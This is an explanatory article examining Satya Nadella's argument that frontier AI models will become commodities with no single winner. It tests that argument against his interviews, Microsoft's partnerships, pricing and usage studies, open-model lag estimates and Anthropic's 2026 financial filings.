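# Satya Nadella's claim that frontier AI models will become commodities with no single winner

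## February 2025: why Nadella expected no single winner

In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he expected several suppliers of AI models instead of one, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published on his podcast as *Satya Nadella* (2025). When Patel raised the idea that the models would become commodities, Nadella replied, "At scale, nothing is commodity." His argument was narrower than the view often credited to him, which is that no single model will dominate, the best models are becoming commodities, and the money will go to whoever builds on top of them.

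Nadella took over Microsoft in 2014, when the company had missed the shift to smartphones and was losing ground in personal computers (Fortune, 2024). He rebuilt it around cloud computing and then around an early investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft now sells at nearly every level of the AI industry. Its cloud business, Azure, makes it a hyperscaler, a company that, like Amazon and Google, rents out computing from very large data centers around the world. It also sells applications such as Office and has rights to OpenAI's models.

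The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Their makers mostly keep them closed and charge for access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run or retrain it. Nadella usually calls such models "open source". Patel also pressed him on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do.

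### Interchangeable, contested, unprofitable

The popular version of Nadella's claim combines three claims. The first is that buyers treat models as interchangeable, which makes them commodities, and competition then pushes their price towards cost. The second is that the market is not winner-take-all, because no supplier ends up with nearly all the sales or profit. The third is that companies making models keep little of what customers pay.

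Suppose three companies each sell $10 billion of model use a year and each pay $4 billion for the computing that serves it. No company has won, but each has a 60% gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supply. That can last if one model is better at code, another is better with long documents, and the customer's lawyers have already approved the contract for the third. If the models were interchangeable, the companies would undercut one another until each received $4.4 billion for the same usage. Their gross margins would drop to about 9%, though their market shares hadn't changed. Even with a 60% margin, a company that also spent $7 billion a year training its next model would lose $1 billion.

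Nadella's February argument is about market shares. He says much less about margins, and some of what he does say points towards high ones.

### From the data center up

Patel began by asking where AI would create value. Nadella said he could give two answers with some confidence, but the only clear one was the hyperscalers. He reasoned that if intelligence is the "log of compute", whoever can do lots of computing wins. Under a logarithmic relation, each further step in capability multiplies the computing needed. If one step takes ten times the computing, two take a hundred times as much and three take a thousand. Using the models adds to the demand, since AI agents carry out tasks by running programs that start more programs. Those need storage and ordinary processors, which Azure also sells.

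This part of the argument does not depend on whether one model company buys the computing or ten do, though a single giant customer would bargain harder and might leave. Nadella conceded as much in Patel's second *Satya Nadella* interview, in November 2025, when he said that anyone operating at large enough scale ends up as their own hyperscaler.

Nadella admitted that things become "a little fuzzy" above the data centers, and his argument about those layers relied mostly on experience. When he began working on Azure, Amazon had a large lead, and investors told him that the cloud was winner-take-all and that Microsoft would never make it. He did not believe them, because he had competed against Oracle and IBM for corporate server customers. He said that corporations and their IT departments "will want multiple suppliers" and that a company only has to be one of them, as Azure came to be.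 In Wallstreetcn's *Microsoft CEO Nadella's latest 20,000-word insight* (2024), an English version of his December 2024 interview on the investors' podcast BG2, one of the hosts says that Azure grew from $1 billion to $66 billion a year under Nadella.

But wanting a second supplier only helps if one has something nearly as good to sell. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis and co-interviewer in November, offered chips as a counterexample, since cars and refrigerators everywhere depend on chips made in Taiwan, whatever their manufacturers might prefer. Buyers can keep a market open while the rivals are close, but if one is years behind, they can do little unless they are willing to pay for worse products while it catches up.

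Nadella also saw open source as a safeguard against a single winner. He had learned at Windows that a closed operating system always acquires an open-source complement, and he expected the same of models, with perhaps "a few closed source" ones and an open alternative acting as a "governor" on them. The owner of the only good model can charge up to what the work is worth to the customer. Once an open-weight model can do most of the same work, the customer can rent computing power and run that instead. The closed model's owner can then charge at most the cost of the alternative plus whatever the closed model's extra quality is worth, so the premium shrinks as the quality gap narrows.

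Windows is an odd example to use for the stronger, popular claim, though. Linux, the open-source operating system, gave corporate customers a real alternative on servers for decades without making Microsoft's software a low-margin business. In Wallstreetcn's version of the BG2 interview, Nadella puts the gross margin on Microsoft's server and client software before the cloud at 98% to 99%.

The supply of open alternatives may also be less reliable this time. Nadella credited Linux's success partly to support from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. Those companies could add to Linux piece by piece, but somebody has to pay for a frontier model's enormous training run before there is anything to share. Nadella thought an alliance might in theory do this better than any single company. His prediction that there will "definitely" be an open alternative, and any lasting check on closed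 models, therefore depends on somebody continuing to pay for new training runs.

He discussed governments in only one sentence, saying that if the technology is as powerful as people claim, "the state is not going to sit around" while private companies spread it across the world. That seems right, but it does not determine how many winners there will be. A worried government might force the leader to share its technology, but it might also license two or three companies it trusts, or adopt the leader as a national champion.

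Nadella made an exception for consumer markets, where he said a winner-take-all network effect was possible in some categories. His example was ChatGPT. He said OpenAI had turned an early lead in models into an application with "real escape velocity", which was always in the top five when he looked at the App Store. For businesses, he expected different winners in different categories. The consumer exception could also affect competition between models, because OpenAI makes frontier models too. A company that wins the consumer market can spend the proceeds on training its next model, which it can then sell to businesses.

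### Ten percent growth

Nadella expected the biggest gains to fall outside the technology industry. He told Patel that the winners would be "the broader industry that uses this commodity", which he described as abundant. He used the word "commodity" more than once in the February interview, to mean that intelligence would be a plentiful input to the economy, something like electricity, not that one company's model is as good as another's.

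His test for whether this had happened was economic growth. He said companies announcing that they had reached AGI were doing "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries, so the threshold is loose. He put present growth in developed countries at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual 2% figure already allows for inflation. Madrona's *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet* (2025) records an event a month later at which he again made economic growth the measure of AI's success.

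Patel calculated that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would add $10 trillion of output each year, and asked whether Microsoft shouldn't then be investing $800 billion instead of $80 billion. Nadella answered that supply cannot run too far ahead of demand, and that he used revenue from customers' actual use of AI to guide how much to build.

The growth test settles little about how model makers would fare. If they collected 5% of that extra $10 trillion, they would have $500 billion in revenue. The users of AI would be by far the biggest winners, as Nadella predicted, but the model makers could still be among the richest companies in history.

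### The exchange about commodities

The popular version of Nadella's claim omits Patel's direct challenge on commoditization. Patel said that somebody could have made the same argument about the cloud twenty years ago, since it is fundamentally "just a chip and a box", yet Microsoft and others found ways to earn amazing margins on it. He also said that an AI good enough to help build better AI could entrench whoever had it first.

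Nadella agreed about the cloud. He said people used to think that anyone could rack and stack servers, and that hosting was a poor business. It turned out to be a real business because running the world's computing across more than 60 regions takes know-how that is "a tough thing to duplicate". He explained that his point about models was only about whether there would be one winner. He likes to enter big markets with room for "a couple of winners", as long as Microsoft is one of them.

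That describes an oligopoly, a market with a few large suppliers, and oligopolies can be very profitable. The passage is therefore evidence against reading the interview as a forecast of thin margins for model makers.

Nadella had a weaker answer to Patel's point about AI improving AI. He said models will always need a hyperscaler's computing and storage, so one company may not be able to pull far ahead with one model and build everything. That need gives the data center owner a share of the profits, but it does not produce a second model company.

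Like the cloud business, frontier AI needs enormous spending up front, which keeps the number of serious suppliers small, and it sells to large organizations that dislike depending on one vendor. A company can also do well in the cloud without dominating it. In November Nadella said that Microsoft has a much lower share of the cloud than it had of the older server market, but that the cloud business is larger "by orders of magnitude".

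Nadella's reason for the cloud's profits applies less well to models, because a trained model is a file, which is easier to copy than sixty regions full of data centers. Its owner can guard the file, but competitors can still learn a good deal from the model's outputs, a weakness Nadella had already raised on BG2 and returned to in November as the "winner's curse". Changing suppliers is probably easier too. A company that leaves a cloud has to move its data and often rebuild software around it, while a company that changes models can sometimes redirect its requests and check that the results are still good. For both reasons, models should be closer to a commodity than the cloud ever was, and their makers should earn less. Patel's point about AI research favors a single winner, because a model, unlike a data center, could help design its successor. We can't judge from the cloud's history which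 of these effects is stronger.

Microsoft also had a financial interest in whether models became commodities. ProMarket connects Nadella's advice about models to an old strategy, "commoditize your complement". A complement is something customers buy alongside your product, and the cheaper it gets, the more they have left to spend on yours. Microsoft once licensed its operating system, MS-DOS, to competing PC makers. They drove down one another's prices and their machines became interchangeable, but the operating system did not. Cheap models would likewise leave customers more to spend on Azure and Office. But as an investor in OpenAI, Microsoft also stood to gain if OpenAI's models stayed valuable.

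### DeepSeek and the popular wording

In late January 2025, about three weeks before the interview, US technology shares tumbled because a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to compete with American AI at a fraction of the cost. Nadella told investors that week that this was "all good news" for a hyperscaler, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks the DeepSeek drama is 'all good news'*. When prices fall, people use more AI and developers write more applications. This is the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use raises total spending on it. For example, if the price halves and usage triples, spending rises by half.

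Patel doubted that price was the problem. He said intelligence already cost him almost nothing and he would happily pay a hundred times more for a smarter model. Nadella replied that models had to become both better and cheaper, and that cheap AI for healthcare could transform developing countries. Both may be right about different customers. But a buyer who will pay that much more for quality does not see models as interchangeable, and a market with enough such buyers will not behave like a commodity market.

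Nadella had made the stronger claim himself in September 2024, in a LinkedIn post for a launch of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Paul Thurrott's *Commodity* quotes him as writing that "models themselves become more of a commodity" as AI grows more capable, and that "all value" comes from how companies steer the models and adapt them to their own data and work. Thurrott read this as a jab at OpenAI. The post also advertised Copilot, which does that kind of adapting.

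By December he had softened the claim. On BG2, according to Wallstreetcn's text, he expected several winners among cloud companies and among models, with network effects mainly in applications, and he did not describe frontier models as a commodity. He said Microsoft and OpenAI had enjoyed two years "pretty much uncontested", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sees OpenAI as the "Google, Microsoft, or Meta…"* (2024), and he doubted that anyone would get such a lead again.

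Some coverage of the February interview still attributed the stronger claim to Nadella. TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella goes on Dwarkesh Patel, dismisses AGI hype* (2025) said he had acknowledged that language models were already commoditized for business use. Business Today's *'Microsoft missed the biggest business model…'* (2025) said he had predicted that no small group of companies would control AI models, but a few lines later quoted him allowing for a few closed ones.

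Nadella did not say "no one model will rule them all" in either interview with Patel. In January 2026 he went further in one respect, saying that there should be "as many models as firms in the world", a line collected in StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. The nearest match is towards the end of the November conversation, when he told Patel that countries would always want an open-source model and more than one supplier, and that this would stop any one model from having "all the runaway deployment". The slogan is a fair paraphrase of that answer, but it omits a condition he had stated earlier the same day, that the market would be winner-take-all if one model were ahead of all the others "with massive distance".

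## November 2025: the "winner's curse" and the dispute over who earns the profit

Nine months after the first interview, Nadella gave a fuller account of why model makers might not keep the profit from their models. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him again, this time with Dylan Patel (no relation) of SemiAnalysis, after the three toured Microsoft's new Fairwater 2 data center in Atlanta. Part of the conversation was about whose profit margins would grow most.

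Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella to imagine models that work alone for days, use any software a person can use, and cost thousands of dollars to hire, like a coworker. He asked why the companies that make such models wouldn't take all the margin. Patel expected scaffolding to matter less as models improved. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, data, memory and permissions for a job. In a coding assistant, it finds the relevant files, lets the model run tests, and stops it from deleting things it shouldn't.

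### How a product could replace its model

Nadella's answer began with a setting called "auto" in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The customer subscribes to the assistant, and the software chooses a model for each request. It can use a cheap model for easy work and save expensive ones for hard work. If two models would do equally well, it picks the cheaper one. Nadella said "the commodity there will be models", since the customer may not know or care whose model did the work.

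The product's owner learns what people ask for, which answers they accept and where the models fail. It can then train an open-weight model further on data from this use. Nadella expected Microsoft and companies like Cursor, a startup that makes an AI code editor, to build in-house models and "offload most of your tasks" to them. The original model maker would keep only the work the in-house models couldn't do.

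Suppose a coding product sends 100 tasks a day to a frontier model at $1 each, and its customers pay $120 for the results. The model's maker receives $100 and the product's owner keeps $20. The owner then retrains an open model and moves 80 of the tasks to it, at 10 cents each. The owner's daily bill drops to $28, leaving $92 before the cost of retraining, and the frontier model maker's revenue falls by 80%.

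The frontier model's maker might raise its price for the 20 remaining tasks, since no other model can do them. At $5 each, it would earn $100 again, and the product's owner would keep only $12, less than at the start. Rival products can also retrain the same open model. If competition lowers the price customers pay to $35, and the frontier model still costs $1 a task, the owner keeps $7 and most of the saving goes to the customers. A model maker could lose sales in this way, but the owner of the scaffolding may not gain what the model maker loses. Cursor's revenue was growing quickly, yet high computing costs left it with a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to The Information.

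### "One copy away"

Nadella said he could argue that a model company "may have a winner's curse". It may have done all the hard work and innovated brilliantly, "except it's one copy away from that being commoditized". If a single open model were about as good, every product's owner could start from that instead, and the original maker would lose the sales meant to pay for its training.

Nadella didn't explain where the copy would come from. A competitor can train on the leader's answers or work out similar methods independently, without stealing the original file. But copying takes time, which the leader can use to sell its model and train the next one. If a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month after computing costs, its maker needs a six-month lead to break even. Whether the leader suffers the "curse" therefore depends on how long copying takes, which Nadella did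 not estimate.

In auction theory, the "winner's curse" is the winning bidder's tendency to overpay. Suppose several oil companies bid for a field that would be worth $100 million to any of them, but their estimates range from $70 million to $130 million. The highest bid will probably come from the company that most overestimated the oil. Experienced bidders protect themselves by offering less than their own estimate. Nadella's model company loses out without misjudging anything. Its model may be worth its full cost to the people who use it, but other companies collect the money. Bidding less would not help, so the company would have to stay ahead, guard its methods, or sell something harder to copy. The auction version could also apply to AI if the labs with the most optimistic forecasts spend the most on computing.

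He also did not predict that any of this would happen. He said that "time will tell" whether the value goes to the model or gets split with the scaffolding, and ended by saying "the argument can be made both ways". Coverage left out this uncertainty. Harvey (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*, wrote that Nadella was "betting everything" on platforms over model makers. But in the interview, Nadella said Microsoft would compete in every layer and build its own models.

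### The margins that rose

Dylan Patel argued the other side using SemiAnalysis estimates from the time, not company accounts. He said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised its gross margin on running them from well below 40% to more than 60% by the end of 2025. Gross margin here is the share of sales left after computing costs. It had risen even though there were more Chinese open models than ever and OpenAI, Google and xAI all had competitive models.

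Nadella said later in the interview that better software had let Microsoft get five, ten, or in some cases perhaps forty times as much output from a given model for the same money and power. If Anthropic's costs fell similarly, its margin would have grown even if its prices hadn't changed. In a commodity market, though, competitors would have passed such savings on to customers, and Anthropic seems to have kept a good part of them. A shortage of computing may be part of the reason, because a rival with no spare capacity can't win customers by undercutting. One year is also a short time for products to gather data and retrain models. The estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that Nadella's mechanism was already affecting the best models, but they don't show that it will fail.

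The interviewers also had estimates for AI coding tools, the market where Nadella's mechanism should have helped Microsoft most:

| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, annual revenue rate | about $500 million | about $1 billion |
| All AI coding tools, annual revenue rate | about $500 million, nearly all Copilot | $5–6 billion |
| Copilot's share | well above half, perhaps near 100% | under 25% |

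By late 2025 Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code each had about as much revenue as Copilot, and OpenAI's Codex was close behind with $700–800 million.

Microsoft owned GitHub, where developers store their code, and VS Code, a popular code editor. It also had the right to use OpenAI's models and a head start in collecting usage data. If scaffolding and data were decisive, Copilot should have kept more of the market. Two of Copilot's main rivals came from model makers that had built their own scaffolding, the reverse of the integration Nadella described. But Cursor, which started out with other companies' models, was doing as well as Claude Code. The figures clearly show that Microsoft was losing its lead, but they show much less clearly which layer was winning.

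### Do Nadella's replies meet the objection?

On margins, Nadella replied that model companies would have to compete too. Speaking as the builder of a tool, he said that if they charged a lot, "I'll substitute you". That threat works where there is a good enough substitute. Anthropic's estimated margin suggests that for much of its business there wasn't one yet, or that customers hadn't bothered to switch.

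He also conceded that the models' own capabilities had "probably" debunked an idea people held a few years earlier, that they could "just wrap a model and build a successful company". His example of a better approach was Excel Agent, for which Microsoft takes a GPT model from OpenAI and teaches it how Excel works internally. The agent can see the formulas instead of just a picture of the spreadsheet, so it can find and fix its own mistakes. He said Microsoft could do this because it had "all the IP from the GPT family". Most software companies don't, so they would need an open model nearly as good. The argument therefore depends again on how far behind the open models are.

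Dwarkesh Patel doubted that such integration would matter once an AI could use a computer as well as a person, because the AI could then read the spreadsheet cells itself or move the data out of Office. Nadella answered that agents would still use specialized tools, because that takes fewer tokens (the chunks of text in which AI companies bill usage) than working through a bare computer. Each agent would also need a computer, an identity, storage and security controls, and Microsoft could charge per agent as it now charges per person. This plan is plausible, but it is little indication of what models will cost, because agents would need all those things whether they were expensive or cheap.

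Nadella defended Copilot's falling share with the argument he had made about the cloud, that a smaller part of a much larger market can be worth more. By SemiAnalysis's estimates he was right, since Copilot's revenue had roughly doubled. He added that rival coding agents were filling GitHub with new code, and that Microsoft would offer many of them in a single subscription, which he compared to cable TV. Dylan Patel objected that GitHub might grow 10% to 20% a year, while revenue from coding agents had grown tenfold. The cable comparison also suggests a risk for Microsoft, because cable companies had to pay high prices for the channels their subscribers refused to give up.

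The reply is good news for Microsoft's shareholders, but it does not answer Dwarkesh Patel's question, because the market can grow enough to make Microsoft richer while the model makers still take most of the profit.

All of this depended on Nadella's condition that no model was ahead of the others "with massive distance". As long as there were several competing models and an open-source check, there would be "enough room" to build value on top of them. (He allowed a similar exception for a single, widely used model that kept learning from all its work.)

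Nadella did not say how much distance counts as massive. One measure is how many of the 100 coding tasks the next-best model could handle. If it can handle 80, the product's owner can move most of its work elsewhere. If it can handle only five, the owner has to pay roughly the leader's price. If it can handle 50, there may be no single winner, but the leader can still charge a great deal for the half that no other model can do. The 2025 estimates look most like this middle case, since several suppliers are strong and at least one earns a healthy gross margin. Nadella's condition is about market share, so a market can meet it while model makers still earn large profits.

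### What Microsoft had at stake

Microsoft had a financial interest in the answer, which is a reason to check Nadella's argument but doesn't show that it is false. Most simply, cheap models benefit Microsoft by lowering the costs of its applications.

Microsoft's data centers are a more complicated case. Nadella wanted to limit how much raw computing Microsoft rented to a few AI labs. He expected much of the company's margin to come from the storage, databases and other services that customers buy along with computing. Dylan Patel pointed out that Oracle was taking the business Microsoft had turned down, and put Oracle's gross margins on it at 35%. Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if the labs became the platforms and other companies bought everything through them. Nadella replied that a real application needs much more than calls to a model, and that Azure would offer all the models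 too.

Two weeks before the interview came out, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, and OpenAI (2025) published the same announcement. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end by 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

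The companies loosened these terms on April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*) and OpenAI (2026) said Microsoft's license would still last through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud. It would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft remained a major shareholder.

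A collapse in the price of models would therefore hurt Microsoft as well as help it. If OpenAI lost half its October 2025 value, Microsoft's stake would lose about $67 billion in value. The division that includes Office and LinkedIn made an operating profit of $84 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report. Protecting that yearly profit is probably worth more to Microsoft than a high price for OpenAI's shares, so Microsoft seems to benefit on balance from cheap models.

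But OpenAI is also a very large customer, and it can't pay for $250 billion of computing unless it earns a lot from its models or investors keep covering the difference. Nadella had told the interviewers that Microsoft didn't want to be "a hoster for one company". *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, or about 11%. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) described an analysis of company filings that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue far higher.

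Microsoft has since diversified its investment in frontier models. Six days after SemiAnalysis published its companion piece to the interview, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would buy $30 billion of Azure computing and that Microsoft would invest in it. *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic* (Bowden, 2025) put the investment at up to $5 billion. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in its results for the quarter to June 2026. It also released its own frontier models that June, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). Microsoft would have little reason to own so much of the business of making models if it were certain that they would become a commodity.

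## 2026: prices, market shares and profits, and Nadella's warning about a few dominant models

When Nadella said in November 2025 that "time will tell" who would keep the value of AI, most of the evidence on margins came from outside estimates. A year later, two groups of economists had published data on what customers buy and what they pay, and Anthropic had shown investors its accounts.

### Last year's ability is cheap

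*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. It grouped models by their scores on standard tests and tracked the lowest price in each group. The price of ability at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell by a factor of about 600 between 2020 and 2026, halving every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle one.

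Yet the average price per token that customers paid on OpenRouter did not fall. Through 2025 it stayed near $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between $2 and $4 per million tokens the model wrote. Customers kept moving to better models, and the makers of closed models charged about the same for new models as for older ones. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Weighted by usage, prices changed in only 0.9% of weeks for closed models, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

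Suppose the best model costs $3, and a year later a better one replaces it at the same price. A buyer who always wants the best model still pays $3, but one who was happy with the first model can now get the same quality from an open model for 30 cents. The price of the older ability has dropped by 90%, although no closed model has become cheaper. A thousandfold fall in the price of GPT-4's ability is therefore very weak evidence of what the maker of the best model can charge.

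Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same test scores. More than 20 companies hosted some of the open models, and their competition kept prices down. But the discount may be smaller near the frontier. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median open frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's seven-month-old GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Some of the new open models are very large (Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), and someone has to pay for the computing even if the model is free.

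### Customers change models more easily than suppliers

Cheaper models only hold down the leaders' prices if customers use them. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined OpenRouter's usage and price data with test scores. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue, and cost about six times as much as open ones. Nagle and Yue calculated that if customers had switched from closed models whenever an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Extending this to the whole market, they estimated that customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, out of estimated spending of $35.1 billion.

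Buyers of a commodity would not pass up savings like that. OpenRouter's users may have found switching too much trouble, trusted a familiar brand, or avoided foreign models. They may also have known that the closed models were better in ways the tests missed, in which case the real savings were smaller. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and the study left out models that companies had retrained for their own use, which is where Nadella expected open models to win. The study is therefore weaker evidence against him than the 95% figure suggests.

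Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft's Azure records that the share of companies using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those companies still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model, so they seem to have been trying out other models rather than dividing work among them. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a company using two models often had only one supplier. Two of the four economists worked at Microsoft, though this result gives little support to Nadella's argument.

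Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of December's ten leading models had existed in February. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, almost all of its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it barely affected other companies' models.

Even among companies hosting the same open model, price only partly determined usage. A host that cut its price by 10% got about 11% more usage, whereas a wheat farmer who charged 10% less than the neighbors would sell out. The estimate is rough because hosts differ in speed and reliability and OpenRouter's own software chooses the host for some requests. The result also casts doubt, at least in the short run, on the Jevons argument that Nadella used after DeepSeek, because total demand should respond to price less than demand for one host does.

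Customers seem to have spread their use across more providers since then. In July 2026 Nadella said the number of Microsoft customers using models from several providers had grown fivefold since January (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). The starting number was probably small, since Azure had only begun selling Anthropic's models in late 2025.

Anthropic's sales are better evidence because they reflect what customers actually spent. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reported that most of the company's revenue came from metered tokens, with less from subscriptions, and customers can often move metered work elsewhere quickly. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew 45% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) linked the slowdown to a run of unpopular Claude Opus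 models and an impressive rival from OpenAI, but also mentioned seasonal effects and customers' concerns about data retention. If the first explanation is right, customers do switch when a competitor catches up. But that competitor was another expensive closed model, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by about $5 billion.

### How far behind is the next-best model?

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the lag between the best open and closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the May gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer on narrower tests, at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months in following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photos.

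The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. FutureSearch cited a US government evaluation that put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

The model maker in the earlier "winner's curse" example needed a six-month lead to break even. With a four-month lead it would lose $1 billion, and with a seven-month lead it would make $500 million. These figures assume that every customer leaves the day an equally good open model appears, but the OpenRouter data suggest that many stay much longer.

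A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, which matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If closed models improve faster, open ones can stay four months behind and still fall further short of the best models customers could buy.

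The leading companies were very close in the spring. In Epoch AI's May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 158.2, 156.6 and 156.2, and the margins of error were far larger than the differences. By November the companies were further apart. On a newer version of its index, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44.

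The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, showed a wider gap. In a table Anthropic published on November 9, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, against about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra about a week later, so the lead may have been brief.

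Suppose there are 100 such projects and the 21 that GPT-6 Astra can do are all among the 41 that Fable can do. A customer could then move about half of Fable's work to OpenAI but would have no alternative for the rest. This is close to the middle case in the earlier discussion of "massive distance". Anthropic also sells one of the two substitutes for the easier half.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a US company publishes before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue in the first half of the year was about 13.5 times as high as a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered the third quarter. The first two revenue figures below are calculated from the half-year total and the 45% growth that followed.

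| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | about $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| April–June | about $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 11% |

The adjusted margin leaves out employees' stock pay and non-cash charitable donations. Anthropic's net loss was far bigger, $104 billion in nine months, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributed $94 billion of it to an accounting charge on financing agreements. The charge arose because notes that investors could convert into shares gained value as Anthropic's value rose, which has almost nothing to do with whether selling models is profitable.

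Operating profit, unlike gross margin, counts the cost of training new models. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, well below the 60% or more that SemiAnalysis had estimated for late 2025. If PitchBook was right, Anthropic had about $5.1 billion left after running its models, spent $4.1 billion of that on training, salaries and everything else, and kept $1 billion as operating profit. So for one quarter, a frontier model maker's sales covered its research costs.

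In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, nearly 30% of its revenue, and went back to a loss. SemiAnalysis, which had argued in mid-2026 that the company had pricing power, had forecast a profit. Anthropic was selling much more than before and paying heavily for the computing it needed, so the loss doesn't look like the result of a price war.

Anthropic's finances fit the prediction Nadella made most confidently in February 2025, that whoever owned the data centers would do well. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, AP reported. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue for a full year would be $68 billion. Nearly half its sales go through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan.

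OpenAI is harder to judge because it filed confidentially for its own share sale on June 8, a week after Anthropic. The two companies' revenues are also hard to compare. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue, while OpenAI counts some of its cloud sales after the cloud company's cut, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method records $100 of revenue and the second $80. The same $20 profit would then be a 20% margin under the first method and a 25% margin under the second.

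### "They're really more than that"

Nadella's view of models changed during the year. In June 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said he had first thought of models as "stateless APIs", services that store nothing between requests, so a customer can send the next request to another provider. He then thought they might be like databases, which hold a company's records and are harder to leave. By the time of the interview, he thought "they're really more than that".

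He also gave a competitor more credit. Asked what had happened to GitHub Copilot, he said credit was due because "Anthropic showed up with a model". He said the change was the "agent loop", in which a model works on a task, checks the result and continues. In November 2025 he had mostly defended Copilot's falling share by pointing out that the market had grown. He now conceded that one company's model had changed that market, which brought him much closer to Dwarkesh Patel's side of the argument.

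Nadella still said that Microsoft's products would work with anybody's model. Stratechery doubted that this was true of Copilot Cowork, an office agent Microsoft had developed with Anthropic. Nadella replied that his own version already ran mostly on GPT models, but according to an editor's note, Microsoft's documentation still listed only Anthropic's. Even if the product's design makes it simple to swap models, customers may have to wait for that option.

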